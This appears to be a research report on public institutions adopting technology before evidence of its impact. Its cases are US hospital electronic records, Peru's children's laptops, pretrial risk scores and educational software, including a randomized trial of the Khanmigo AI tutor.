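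Before it voted, Congress also had an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (2009), which predicted in January 2009 that the bill would reduce national health costs by about 0.3% between 2011 and 2019. Americans were spending about $2.5 trillion a year on health care, so the predicted saving was around $7.5 billion a year, roughly a tenth of RAND's forecast. The two figures measure different things, because the budget office counted only the savings from adoption that the law would bring forward, but those were the savings relevant to Congress's decision. The office expected the government to pay out a net $30 billion in bonuses and to save about $12 billion on federal health benefits.

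Peter Orszag ran the budget office when it published its 2008 review. By the time of the vote, he was Obama's budget director, and described electronic records to the Post as a "key first step" towards a better health system. Someone can hold both views, since doctors may need electronic records before other reforms can work. But that argument depends on the other reforms happening, and HITECH paid for the records first.

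### Why hospitals didn't wait

Before 2009, hospitals had been slow to buy electronic medical records systems. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) gives two possible reasons. The hospital paid for the system while insurers would receive much of the saving, so a hospital might refuse a system that was good for the country. Or many hospitals may have doubted that the systems would deliver what vendors promised, and waited to see whether they did. A subsidy corrects the first problem, but if the second was the real reason, the subsidy paid hospitals to buy before they had the evidence they were waiting for.

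The payment schedule made waiting expensive. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid a hospital a full bonus in its first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount in the next three. If the first bonus was $2 million, the total came to $5 million. Hospitals that started in 2014 or 2015 received smaller bonuses, and those that started later received none. From October 2014, Medicare also reduced its ordinary payments to hospitals that weren't using the technology as required. A hospital that waited for the results of a five-year trial would have lost its bonus and then had its ordinary payments reduced.

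Hospital adoption of electronic health records rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. Dranove and colleagues think that independent hospitals would have bought most of these systems within a few years even without the HITECH Act.

HITECH required certification, and *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (2026) describes how approved bodies reviewed each vendor's product before hospitals installed it. Hospitals also had to use the systems for certain tasks, such as recording patient data and sending reminders to doctors. Neither requirement made anyone show that patients were healthier or care was cheaper. KFF Health News' *Health Information Technology Lobby Group Rallies Support for Certification Group* reports that HIMSS asked the government to give the job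 of certifying products to a commission with ties to HIMSS.

### RAND's explanation in 2013

Seven years after the forecast, two other RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones (2013), examined what had become of the savings in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*. They found that quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if they had improved at all. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and health care providers that had bought computers without changing how they worked. They wrote that their colleagues' forecast was unfulfilled "not because of shortcomings in their analysis", and that the benefits should still arrive once its conditions were met.

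They also pointed out that national health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. That is weak evidence against electronic records, since nobody knows what spending would have been without them. Low adoption is a better defense of RAND's forecast, which depended on hospitals and doctors using the software. Only 27% of hospitals and 40% of doctors had even a basic system by then.

The rest of the explanation is less convincing. If every disappointing result is blamed on bad implementation, no result could ever show that the technology doesn't save money. Hillestad and colleagues had reasoned this way about studies of individual hospitals, and Kellermann and Jones applied the same reasoning to the whole country. Vendors were also responsible for some of the missing conditions. Kellermann and Jones write that the leading companies had not designed their systems to communicate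 with one another, yet the forecast, which vendors paid for, had assumed that the systems would do so.

*More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information*, RAND's 2013 press release for the new study, recommends systems that are easier to use and can share data. By then, many hospitals had chosen a system and started collecting their payments.

### Peru's laptops

The US government at least had a forecast for electronic records, but Peru's government ordered more than 250,000 laptops for schoolchildren based on much less information.

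One Laptop per Child, a nonprofit founded by MIT professor Nicholas Negroponte, planned to sell governments a sturdy $100 laptop that children could use to teach themselves, although the price ended up closer to $200. By 2012 it had distributed more than 2.5 million laptops in 46 countries. Peru had bought by far the most, according to MPR News' *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (2012).

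When Peru's education minister announced the program in 2007, the first 100 computers were supposed to be for experiments, according to OLPC News' *OLPC Peru*. The ministry tried laptops in Arahuay, an Andean village of about 800 people. At least eight full-time staff, besides the school's own teachers, helped start the project there, according to OLPC News' *One Laptop Per Peruvian Child in Arahuay*. A trial in one school with that much help could reveal practical problems, but it had no comparison group and couldn't show how much children would learn in thousands of schools without the extra staff.

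Peru's government ordered 260,000 laptops before its pilot in Arahuay had finished. Webster (2007), in *Peru Signs Up for 260,000 OLPC Laptops*, reported the contract a month after the laptop went into mass production. At $188 each, the laptops would cost about $49 million. That same month, according to The Spokesman-Review, a ministry psychologist was still studying Arahuay to plan the national rollout in March. By then, the pilot could no longer affect the decision to buy the laptops, though it could affect how the ministry distributed them.

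Peru had reason to want change, because the World Economic Forum had just ranked its primary education last among 131 countries, as The Honolulu Advertiser reported in *Laptops for the poor prove their worth*. Oscar Becerra, who ran the program, later said the ministry had known from the start that it couldn't improve the teachers. Laptops seemed to offer a way around that problem by letting children teach themselves.

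The laptops also made good publicity. KPBS's *Laptops May Change the Way Rural Peru Learns* (2008) reports that government advertisements with the slogan "Peru moves ahead!" presented them as proof that education was the top priority. Many people who had worked in education for years told KPBS that the government was looking for a quick fix. A minister can be photographed handing over a laptop on a definite day, whereas better teaching takes years. That probably influenced the choice, but no official is on record as saying so.

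Negroponte also discouraged testing. "The days of pilot projects are over," he told an audience in 2006, adding that countries that wanted to try a few thousand machines first could go to the back of the line. Robert Kozma, a researcher on classroom technology, objected in *One Laptop Per Child and Premature Scaling*, published by OLPC News. He proposed trying the laptops in a small sample of schools for several months or a full year, with goals set in advance and a final test run by independent researchers. Children would still get their laptops somewhat later if the project's predictions were right, and poor countries would be the least able to recover the money if the predictions were wrong.

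One reader who disagreed argued that a computer has so many uses that a study of schoolwork would miss most of the benefit to a village. Another, Luis Ramirez, who was campaigning for the laptops in Chile, wrote that his government could either take a risk on them or spend four or five years on the standard route. He granted that evidence mattered for education, but thought there was also a political case based on equality and dignity. A third supporter pointed to videos of happy pupils and to more than 7,000 laptops already in test schools. When someone asked for the results from those schools, the site's editor replied that a search for reports had found nothing.

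The argument about delay was weaker in Peru than it sounds, because many children would have to wait for laptops whatever happened. The government couldn't afford laptops for everyone at once and decided to begin with the poorest and most remote schools, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Logistics unhinge Peru's laptop dreams* (2013). The ministry could have drawn lots among those schools to decide the order, as Campbell recommended. Researchers eventually ran a randomized trial in rural Peru, and their report, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), notes at the start that many countries were adopting the laptops aggressively without evidence of their effects.

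When Negroponte asked the World Bank to support the project, the bank's staff told its president that they weren't ready to back it because there was too little empirical evidence, according to an account in the Inter-American Dialogue's *ICTs in Education*. The Peruvian ministry faced the same lack of evidence, but unlike the bank's staff, it had to answer to voters for the state of Peru's schools.

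### Risk scores in pretrial courts

American courts turned to risk scores largely because the jails were full of people who hadn't been tried. In 2011, about six in ten people in local jails were still waiting for their cases to end. Many were there because they couldn't afford bail. Reformers hoped a score would help judges release more people safely.

Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 463 in 2011. It told judges to consider a risk score and generally to release low-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The law also reduced penalties for some drug offences, and supporters expected it to save $422 million over ten years. The state's pretrial agency already had a risk score, which judges used at first. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the tool used in Dane County, did not exist yet. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, began the research for the PSA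 in 2011. Its researchers built the tool from about 750,000 past cases, and Kentucky's courts switched to it in July 2013.

The foundation charged nothing for the PSA and helped courts introduce it. By mid-2015, nearly 30 states, counties and cities were using it or preparing to. New Jersey was the most ambitious. A 2013 study found that 12% of the people in its jails were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. In 2014, the legislature passed a law that nearly eliminated money bail and required courts to use a risk assessment starting in January 2017.

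The finding about $2,500 bail showed that New Jersey had a serious problem, but it could not show that a risk score would solve it. The law called for an objective, standardized tool based on data about missed court dates and danger to the community, so it required accuracy evidence. The foundation's own report on its first six months in Kentucky came closest to impact evidence. The foundation compared outcomes before and after the switch and reported that releases had gone up while crime by released defendants had gone down. This comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period.

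Bail reformers had a better argument for moving quickly than Peru's ministry did. Courts had never tested money bail either, and each month of delay kept people in jail who might lose their jobs or homes. But New Jersey could have restricted money bail without adopting a risk score. Because it introduced both statewide on the same day, nobody can credit a later fall in the jail population to the score alone.

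The foundation also paid for randomized trials of the PSA, including the one in Dane County. This is evidence against the idea that sponsors avoid rigorous tests of popular tools, although a foundation that gives its tool away has less to lose than a company. But the trials began only after dozens of courts had signed up.

### Medicines before and after 1962

Drugs may be easier to test than software, but the history of US drug law suggests that this is not the main reason companies test them before sale. Companies used to sell pills without proving that they worked.

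In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In response, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it was effective. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 added a requirement that companies provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let them sell a drug.

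The new standard also applied to drugs that had come onto the market since 1938, so the FDA had to review them. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective, or about three in ten. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades. The formula of a pill was as stable in 1950 as it was in 1970, so the law, rather than the technology, explains why testing came after sale in the earlier period and before it in the later one.

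The same rule might not work for software. A company can test a pill in a few hospitals and expect it to act similarly elsewhere, but a records system may save time in one hospital and waste it in another. A patent also gives a drug company years of sales to recover the cost of a trial, while a software product may be out of date before its trial ends. These differences affect how much a rule would cost and how long its results would stay useful, but a government could still make one. Even the drug rule has gained exceptions, such as accelerated approval on early signs of benefit.

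The way Congress passed the 1962 law may explain why other fields have nothing like it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly over prices, and his bill was in trouble. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The outcry got the bill passed, and with it a requirement that drugs be proven effective. That requirement would not have prevented the disaster, because thalidomide was dangerous even though it worked as a sedative.

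Tutoring software that teaches nothing is unlikely to cause a scandal of that kind, because without a comparison group neither pupils nor their parents can tell that the pupils learned less than they might have.

### Incentives in the three fields

The table below marks an incentive as documented if it appears in a law, a contract, an official statement or an account of the decision. It marks an incentive as inferred if it follows from who paid and who benefited, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced anyone.

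| Incentive to deploy early | Hospitals (HITECH) | Schools (Peru's laptops) | Courts (pretrial scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money with a deadline | Documented: bonuses shrank each year and penalties followed | None found, though Negroponte told countries that wanted pilots to go to the back of the line | Partly documented: New Jersey's law set a starting date, but the foundation's help did not depend on one |
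| A visible launch | Documented: the spending fulfilled a campaign promise | Documented for the advertising; inferred as a reason for buying | Inferred: legislators could show that they were acting on crowded jails |
| Evidence in the hands of the tool's promoters | Documented: vendors sponsored the main forecasts | Inferred: supporters cited test schools, but no results were public | Documented: the foundation built the PSA and published the first report on its effects |
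| Harm that falls on others | Inferred: patients suffer from errors that a bad system causes | Inferred: pupils lose if the money could have bought something better | Inferred: defendants and crime victims bear the cost of bad decisions |
| No requirement to prove impact before use | Documented: certification covered functions, not patients' health | Documented: Peru signed before its pilot had finished | Documented: New Jersey's law required a tool based on data, not proof that using it helped |

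## Surveys of how much evidence buyers have

Vendors and buyers can gather proof of impact even where no law requires it. To find out how often they do, researchers have searched for published studies of popular products and asked buyers what they check.

### Software in American schools

The average American school district used 2,739 different digital tools in the 2023–24 school year, according to THE Journal's *Evidence in Ed Tech* (2024). No district could run a trial of every one, so districts have to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

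The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) of 2015 requires schools to spend certain federal funds on evidence-backed programs and recognizes four levels of evidence. In January 2026 Instructure, which makes classroom software, and InnovateEDU, a nonprofit, compared 150 widely used tools with those levels. They chose the tools from browser data collected between August and December 2025. For each tool, they looked for public studies that a recognized outside reviewer had accepted and recorded the highest level the tool had reached (Instructure, 2026).

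| ESSA level | What it takes | Tools built for education that reach this level and no higher |
|---|---|---|
| I | A well-designed experiment, such as an RCT, with a significant positive result | 2% |
| II | A significant positive result from a well-designed comparison without random assignment | 5% |
| III | A significant link between using the tool and better results, after statistical adjustment for other differences between pupils | 14% |
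| IV | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, and a study planned or under way | 19% |
| None | | 60% |

Among general consumer products that schools also use, only 2% had evidence at any level.

GovTech's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* explains that Level IV requires no results because Congress wanted to leave room for new products. If every product needed a finished study, schools couldn't use this money to try new ones. But Level IV accounts for almost half of the 40% of education tools with recognized evidence. Another 14% of all tools have only a Level III study, in which pupils' own diligence may still explain the result. That leaves 7% of all tools with the kind of comparison that usually counts as impact evidence.

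Even 7% could be too high, because the audit recorded each tool's best result. A product that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of a significant positive result in one trial. If its vendor runs ten trials, the chance of at least one such result is 22%. Level I excludes tools with strong negative evidence, but not tools with several trials that found no effect. The method, as Instructure describes it, also doesn't check whether a study tested the version now in use. But 7% could also be too low, because the audit missed any good study that a vendor had kept private or never sent to a reviewer.

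Instructure stands to gain commercially if districts start demanding evidence, so it has a reason to draw attention to how little there is. It bought LearnPlatform, whose products include evaluations and ESSA evidence badges, as reported in THE Journal's *Instructure Acquires Ed Tech Evaluation Provider LearnPlatform* (2023). It advertises "Evidence as a Service" on the web page for its *2026 Evidence Report* (2026) and promotes its own Level III research in the press release.

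An earlier edition of the audit found that just over 25% of the most-used education products met ESSA requirements, according to K-12 Dive (2023). The rise to 40% may be real progress, but some of it could come from vendors that have only planned a study.

Older figures suggest that few buyers asked for evidence. UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023) reports a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 US states in which 11% said they requested peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product. In the United Kingdom, 7% of education technology companies had run a randomised controlled trial. A vendor has little reason to pay for a trial if nine in ten customers won't ask about it, although customers may not ask because so few vendors have run one.

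UNESCO also reports that education technology products change every 36 months on average. That is long enough for a one-year trial of test scores, but much too short for a study that follows pupils from grade 5 to graduation.

### Generative AI in schools

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated a Stanford review of research on generative AI in education. They added 868 papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, more than doubling the review's database. Of the new papers, 201 were randomized trials or other studies that tried to estimate an effect, and 32 met the review's standard for strong evidence, bringing the total that met it to 52.

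A language model screened the 201 papers and passed 97 to human reviewers, so it may have discarded some good studies. The database consists mostly of preprints and could miss work that appeared only in journals. Still, the review is a much better guide to what researchers know than the ESSA audit is, because it includes studies that found no benefit or harm.

Only six of the 32 new studies took place in American schools. Most of the others involved college students, and the most common subjects were science and computing, not reading or mathematics. A head teacher would find very little evidence on whether a chatbot will help nine-year-olds read.

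None of the 52 studies establishes a lasting gain in learning. Some American studies found that students still did better three days to a week later, but that is short compared with a school year. Walker and colleagues also found that students often report a better experience with AI even when they learn no more. A school that chose its software by asking students what they liked could easily pick a program that doesn't help them learn.

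### Predictive models in hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to get worse or miss an appointment. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis of 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the hospitals used such models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy and 44% had checked for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. Both figures refer to checks on the health system's own data, according to Healthcare Dive. Local checks matter because a model can do much worse in a new hospital than its vendor reported, as happened with the company Epic's widely used sepsis warning system.

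The figures looked far better a year later. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of those hospitals, 82% had checked their models for accuracy, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

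Most of the apparent jump comes from a different way of counting. Hospitals could answer that they had checked all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 82% includes hospitals that had checked only a few, whereas Nong's figures are close to the brief's 2023 figures for hospitals that had checked all or most. The brief gives both measures for both years:

| What hospitals checked | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
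|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Practice improved, mainly because more hospitals checked most of their models instead of a few. Only hospitals in larger systems improved. The share of them that had checked accuracy for all or most models rose from 66% to 76%, while the share among independent hospitals went from 44% to 41%. A hospital system may set one policy for all its members, so a few such decisions could account for much of the national change.

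According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that a hospital might not check for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, and the belief that nobody requires it. Those reasons would apply most to small independent hospitals, which have less money and fewer specialists.

Even if a hospital checks every model for accuracy and bias, those checks don't show whether patients did better, and the survey had no separate question about that. A hospital could answer yes to "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring" if it had studied patients' health, but also if its staff had only watched for software faults.

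Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in the 2025 survey, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of appointments. Part of the increase arose because the 2025 survey also counted tools that work outside the hospital's record system. The share using tools connected to that system was 61%, still almost double the previous year's figure. The paper covers which hospitals adopted these tools and what they used them for, but not whether anyone evaluated them. The figures on checking therefore date from before most hospitals used generative AI.

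### Risk scores in courts

Nobody keeps an official count of the courts that use pretrial risk scores, and estimates differ widely. *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices*, by Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey in which 48% of counties with at least 25,000 residents had introduced a score. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* describes a database, compiled by campaigners, that lists more than 1,000 counties using scores, about a third of the national total. The two figures are compatible because the survey left out the smallest counties, which are less likely to use a score.

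Researchers validate a pretrial risk tool locally by comparing its predictions with what defendants released in that place went on to do. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *2009 Survey of Pretrial Services Programs* found that 48% of programs had never validated their tool, the same share as in 2001.

A later survey seems more encouraging, but its figure for pretrial tools comes from only 12 states. In 2017, 83% of them used a validated tool, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment*. The question went only to states with a single statewide tool. Most pretrial tools are chosen locally, so the survey left out the places least likely to have the money for a validation study. Across all stages of criminal justice, 58% of the tools that states had bought from outside had no local validation.

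The best recent count, *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* (UNC School of Government Criminal Justice Innovation Lab, 2024), covers one state. In 2024, 23 counties there reported using a pretrial risk score, and 11 of them named the one they used. Four of the 11 had validated their score on local data, and one of those checks found that it predicted poorly for certain demographic groups. Another county had written its own tool and never validated it.

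The PSA, the score used in Dane County, has been studied more than most. The Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools* lists at least five states and 59 other counties using it by about 2020. *PSA Research*, from its promoters at Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists validation studies from about eight places. The list is incomplete, but even if twice as many places had studies, most users would still be relying on results from somewhere else.

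The studies on the list generally find that the score predicts better than chance, but only modestly. In Fulton County, Georgia, a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Very few courts had begun to look for evidence of risk scores' impact. The campaigners who built the database also questioned officials in 56 jurisdictions, and The Appeal reports that roughly two-thirds did not track the scores' effect on their jail population. The campaigners opposed the scores, which may have affected whom they reached and what they asked. Still, it is striking that so many officials said they weren't measuring this effect, since jail crowding was a main reason for adopting the scores.

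### Missing studies and flattering answers

Where studies are rare, the lack of one is only weak evidence that a tool does not work. In a hypothetical market, half of all products work, and 10% of the working ones have a published trial, compared with 5% of the rest. A product with no trial then has a 49% chance of working, barely below the 50% chance for any product. If 80% of working products and 20% of the others had trials, the chance for a product without one would fall to 20%. American school software is much closer to the first case, so the 60% of education tools with no recognized evidence should not be counted as failures.

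Buyers' answers probably err in the other direction. The chief information officer typically fills in the hospital survey, and has a reason to present the hospital's software as well managed. In 2024 only about 3% of hospitals using predictive models said they had checked none for accuracy, while 15% said they didn't know. If the person who knows most about a hospital's technology is unaware of any check, there may well have been none. Only 51% of hospitals replied. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and ownership, but couldn't adjust for the possibility that careful hospitals are more willing to answer.

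Survey respondents can also truthfully report an evaluation that was poor. Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the PSA in 2015, and researchers published an analysis of the results the next year. Another team repeated that analysis in 2021 and could not reproduce the findings, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. An official surveyed in 2017 could have honestly said that the county had evaluated its tool.

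## Randomized trials of education technology

Few buyers have good evidence about the educational software they use, but researchers have run some large trials. The No Child Left Behind Act, the 2002 federal schools law, required one of the first. By the time the trial's results came out in April 2007, educational software was a $2 billion-a-year industry, according to American School & University's *Software doesn't boost student performance, study says* (2007).

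### The US government's software trial

*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) tested software for reading in grades 1 and 4, mathematics in grade 6, and algebra. The US Department of Education chose 16 products from 160 that companies had submitted. It favored products with some earlier evidence of effectiveness, and 12 of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards, so the products tested were, if anything, likely to be more effective than typical educational software.

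The researchers recruited 132 schools, most of them poorer than average. Within each school they randomly assigned volunteer teachers to use a product or to teach as usual. They tested pupils in the autumn of 2004 and again the next spring. Vendors trained the teachers, and the researchers bought extra computers and headphones for schools that needed them.

| Subject | Pupils | Average license fee per pupil | Hours on the software that year | Score with the software | Score without it |
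|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 reading | 2,619 | $100 | Almost 30 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Grade 4 reading | 2,265 | $96 | 7 for one product, 20 for another | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Grade 6 mathematics | 3,136 | $18 | 17 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra | 1,404 | $15 | 15 | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The algebra scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores are on a scale from 1 to 99, with a national average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 21. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

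The gap in grade 6 mathematics is about 0.07 standard deviations. It may be due to chance, since the 81 grade 6 teachers who took part were too few to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. But it is about as large as the effect reported as a success in a Tennessee trial nineteen years later. The 2007 results are therefore good evidence that the software didn't produce large gains, and much weaker evidence that it produced none.

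The software industry's trade association blamed the way schools had used the products, citing too little time on the software and a poor match with local lessons (THE Journal, *DOE Software Study*, 2007). Pupils had spent only about a tenth of their reading or mathematics time on it. Dynarski replied that the teachers had been trained and supported, and that the time they gave the software reflected their professional judgment (Trotter, *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate*, 2007).

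The industry's objection resembles RAND's decision to discount results from hospitals where electronic records had been disappointing. The trial measured the results a district can expect when it gives a product to its own teachers.

Critics also said that one year was too soon to judge. Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues checked this in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2009) with 115 teachers who continued for a second year with new pupils. Effects improved significantly for the algebra products, got significantly worse for the grade 6 products, and didn't change detectably for the reading products.

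The 2009 report also gave separate results for ten products. Companies had volunteered on the understanding that the researchers would publish only group averages, which would have protected any one vendor from a public failure. Pritchett's theory predicts this kind of caution, although some companies then complained that the 2007 report had left out their individual results.

One of the ten products, a grade 4 reading program called LeapTrack, had a statistically significant benefit, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile. But with ten products tested, one such result could well be luck. Destination Reading had almost the same estimated effect (1.91 points, compared with 1.97 for LeapTrack), but its confidence interval ran from −1.56 to 5.38. A district could not have used these figures to choose between the two.

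Around nine in ten teachers said they would use the products again. Teachers could see whether pupils were working, but not how much the same pupils would have learned without the software. Dynarski advised undecided buyers not to expect these products to raise test scores, according to Viadero's *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores* (2009).

The product results came out more than five years after companies had submitted their software, and some companies had since sold their product lines. If products change every 36 months on average, as UNESCO reports, many of the tested versions were probably out of date. The trial was therefore too late to help a district choose a product. It could still inform later decisions about federal subsidies, but Congress had cut the main subsidy from $700 million to $272 million before the first report, according to Government Executive's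 *Missing the Mark* (2007).

### Peru's laptops after fifteen months and ten years

Peru ordered its laptops before its pilot had finished, but later allowed a proper experiment. It randomly selected 567 of 956 poor rural primary schools to receive a laptop for every child. Researchers used different subsets of these schools for a short-term study and a long-term one.

The short study, *Technology and Child Development*, covered 318 schools. After 15 months, schools in the program had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12. Pupils used computers much more at school and at home, but their scores in mathematics and language were no better. The first version of the paper, from February 2012, did report some gains in general cognitive skills.

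In *Laptops in the Long-Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2024) examined whether results would improve once teachers had longer to learn how to use the laptops. They followed 531 other schools from the original group, 296 with the program and 235 without, using national exam results and school records until 2019. Second-grade scores showed no sign of improving over time, and the researchers could rule out average gains above 0.05 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in reading. Pupils who had attended the laptop schools did no better in eighth grade and were no more likely to enroll at university.

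Some comparison schools also began receiving laptops in 2011, and by 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil. That would make any effect, good or bad, look smaller. But *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the earlier years, when the gap in access was wider.

Different versions of the research appear to give conflicting results on harm. The web abstract for *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024) reports "negative and significant effects" on finishing primary and secondary school on time, while *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect on completing either level.

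The estimated fall in on-time primary completion barely changed, from 2.2 percentage points in the 2024 paper to 2.1 in the 2026 summary. The two accounts differ mostly in how the researchers treated the number of outcomes they had tested. In the 2024 paper, they also calculated a q-value, which allows for the greater chance of a false alarm when many outcomes are tested. For on-time completion it was 0.134, which means that about 13% of results at least that strong should be expected to be false alarms. The usual limit is 5% or 10%.

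The body of the 2024 paper warned readers to treat the result with caution for this reason, but the web abstract omitted the warning. By April 2025 the researchers had combined their results into two measures, academic performance and years of schooling, partly to avoid testing so many outcomes. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025) reports that both effects were slightly negative and neither was significant.

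The laptops may still have held some pupils back. In schools without the laptops, 86.9% of primary pupils moved up a grade each year, and the share in the laptop schools was one percentage point lower. After an adjustment for multiple tests, that difference was only just significant at the 10% level. Even in the 2024 version, pupils in the laptop schools were no less likely to finish primary school eventually.

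A 2013 survey of 140 of the schools suggests why scores didn't rise. Many more teachers in the laptop schools had received training, but they were no more skilled with computers. These teachers used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than the 3.7 hours in comparison schools. Pupils became much better at using this particular laptop, by about 0.4 SD, but didn't improve on an overall index of cognitive skills.

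The laptops also had no internet access. A separate study of Peruvian schools, which Cueto and colleagues cite, found gains of 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after schools got an internet connection. That study wasn't a randomized trial, so other changes in those schools may explain part of the gain.

The first results came out about four years after Peru launched the program in 2008. They gave a credible estimate while the laptops were still in use and governments were still deciding whether to buy more, so the evidence had caught up by this report's definition. It came too late for the comparison schools in the short study, because the government had decided to give them laptops too once the study ended in 2011. The ten-year results appeared in 2024, after many of the original laptops had broken or gone missing. Those results could still inform similar purchases, but Peru had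 already handed out about a million tablets during the pandemic.

### Software that raised scores

Maine already gave every seventh-grade pupil a laptop, so researchers there could test a particular use of laptops rather than the effect of providing them. In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (2016), Roschelle and colleagues reported on a trial that randomly assigned 43 Maine schools to use ASSISTments or continue with their usual homework. ASSISTments is an online homework program that gives pupils hints and immediate feedback, and shows teachers which questions the class got wrong. Among the 2,850 pupils in the trial, ASSISTments raised mathematics scores by about 0.18 standard deviations.

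An Indian trial of supervised practice on Khan Academy, a nonprofit website with video lessons and exercises, found a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. Sal Khan, the site's founder, reports this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*.

In both cases, schools built the software into work that pupils were expected to do, and an adult could see whether they had done it. When schools only give pupils a laptop or a password, most barely use the software. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the median American user of Khan Academy practices for only a few hours a year. Vendors can then point to impressive results among the few heavy users, a misleading comparison of the kind Campbell described.

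Supervision alone isn't enough, since the teachers in the 2007 trial also had training and set aside class time. The quality of the teaching that software replaces matters too. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of mathematics practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, with larger effects where the alternative is especially weak.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor, in 2023. It asks guiding questions and is designed not to give pupils the answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their normal sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

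The program raised scores by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations per school year, which was not quite statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −0.01 to 0.13). The estimated effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when pupils practiced more. The second-year effect was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show that the effects in the two years differed.

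No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the AI. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their result with an earlier, non-randomized study of the platform. That study estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Pupils in the Tennessee program averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, which at those rates would give a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without any AI. The actual gain of 0.08 SD is within that range.

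Khanmigo probably added little because pupils rarely talked to it. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers to its questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". Only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

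The main estimate of the remedial program's effect, 0.08 SD, includes the roughly two in five pupils who left as their scores improved. Sal Khan thinks the more important number is 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year in the program. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average effect of 0.08 by the share of pupils taking part, about 0.6. Khan incorrectly says they isolated the pupils who stayed.

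Pupils left the program when they did well. If the software helped some pupils enough to leave, those who stayed would be the ones it had helped least, and comparing only them would understate its effect. Dividing by the participation rate avoids this bias, but is valid only if the program does nothing for pupils after they leave. If they keep some of the benefit, the estimate of 0.14 is too high.

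Khan's figure of 0.14 is a reasonable guide for a district that wants to know what the program might do for a pupil who stays all year. Khan is also right that competing with other software is a harder test than competing with none. But the figure is not a separate finding with its own evidence, and it doesn't describe active users of the AI tutor, because most of the pupils it covers hardly used the tutor.

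### Gemini in Sierra Leone

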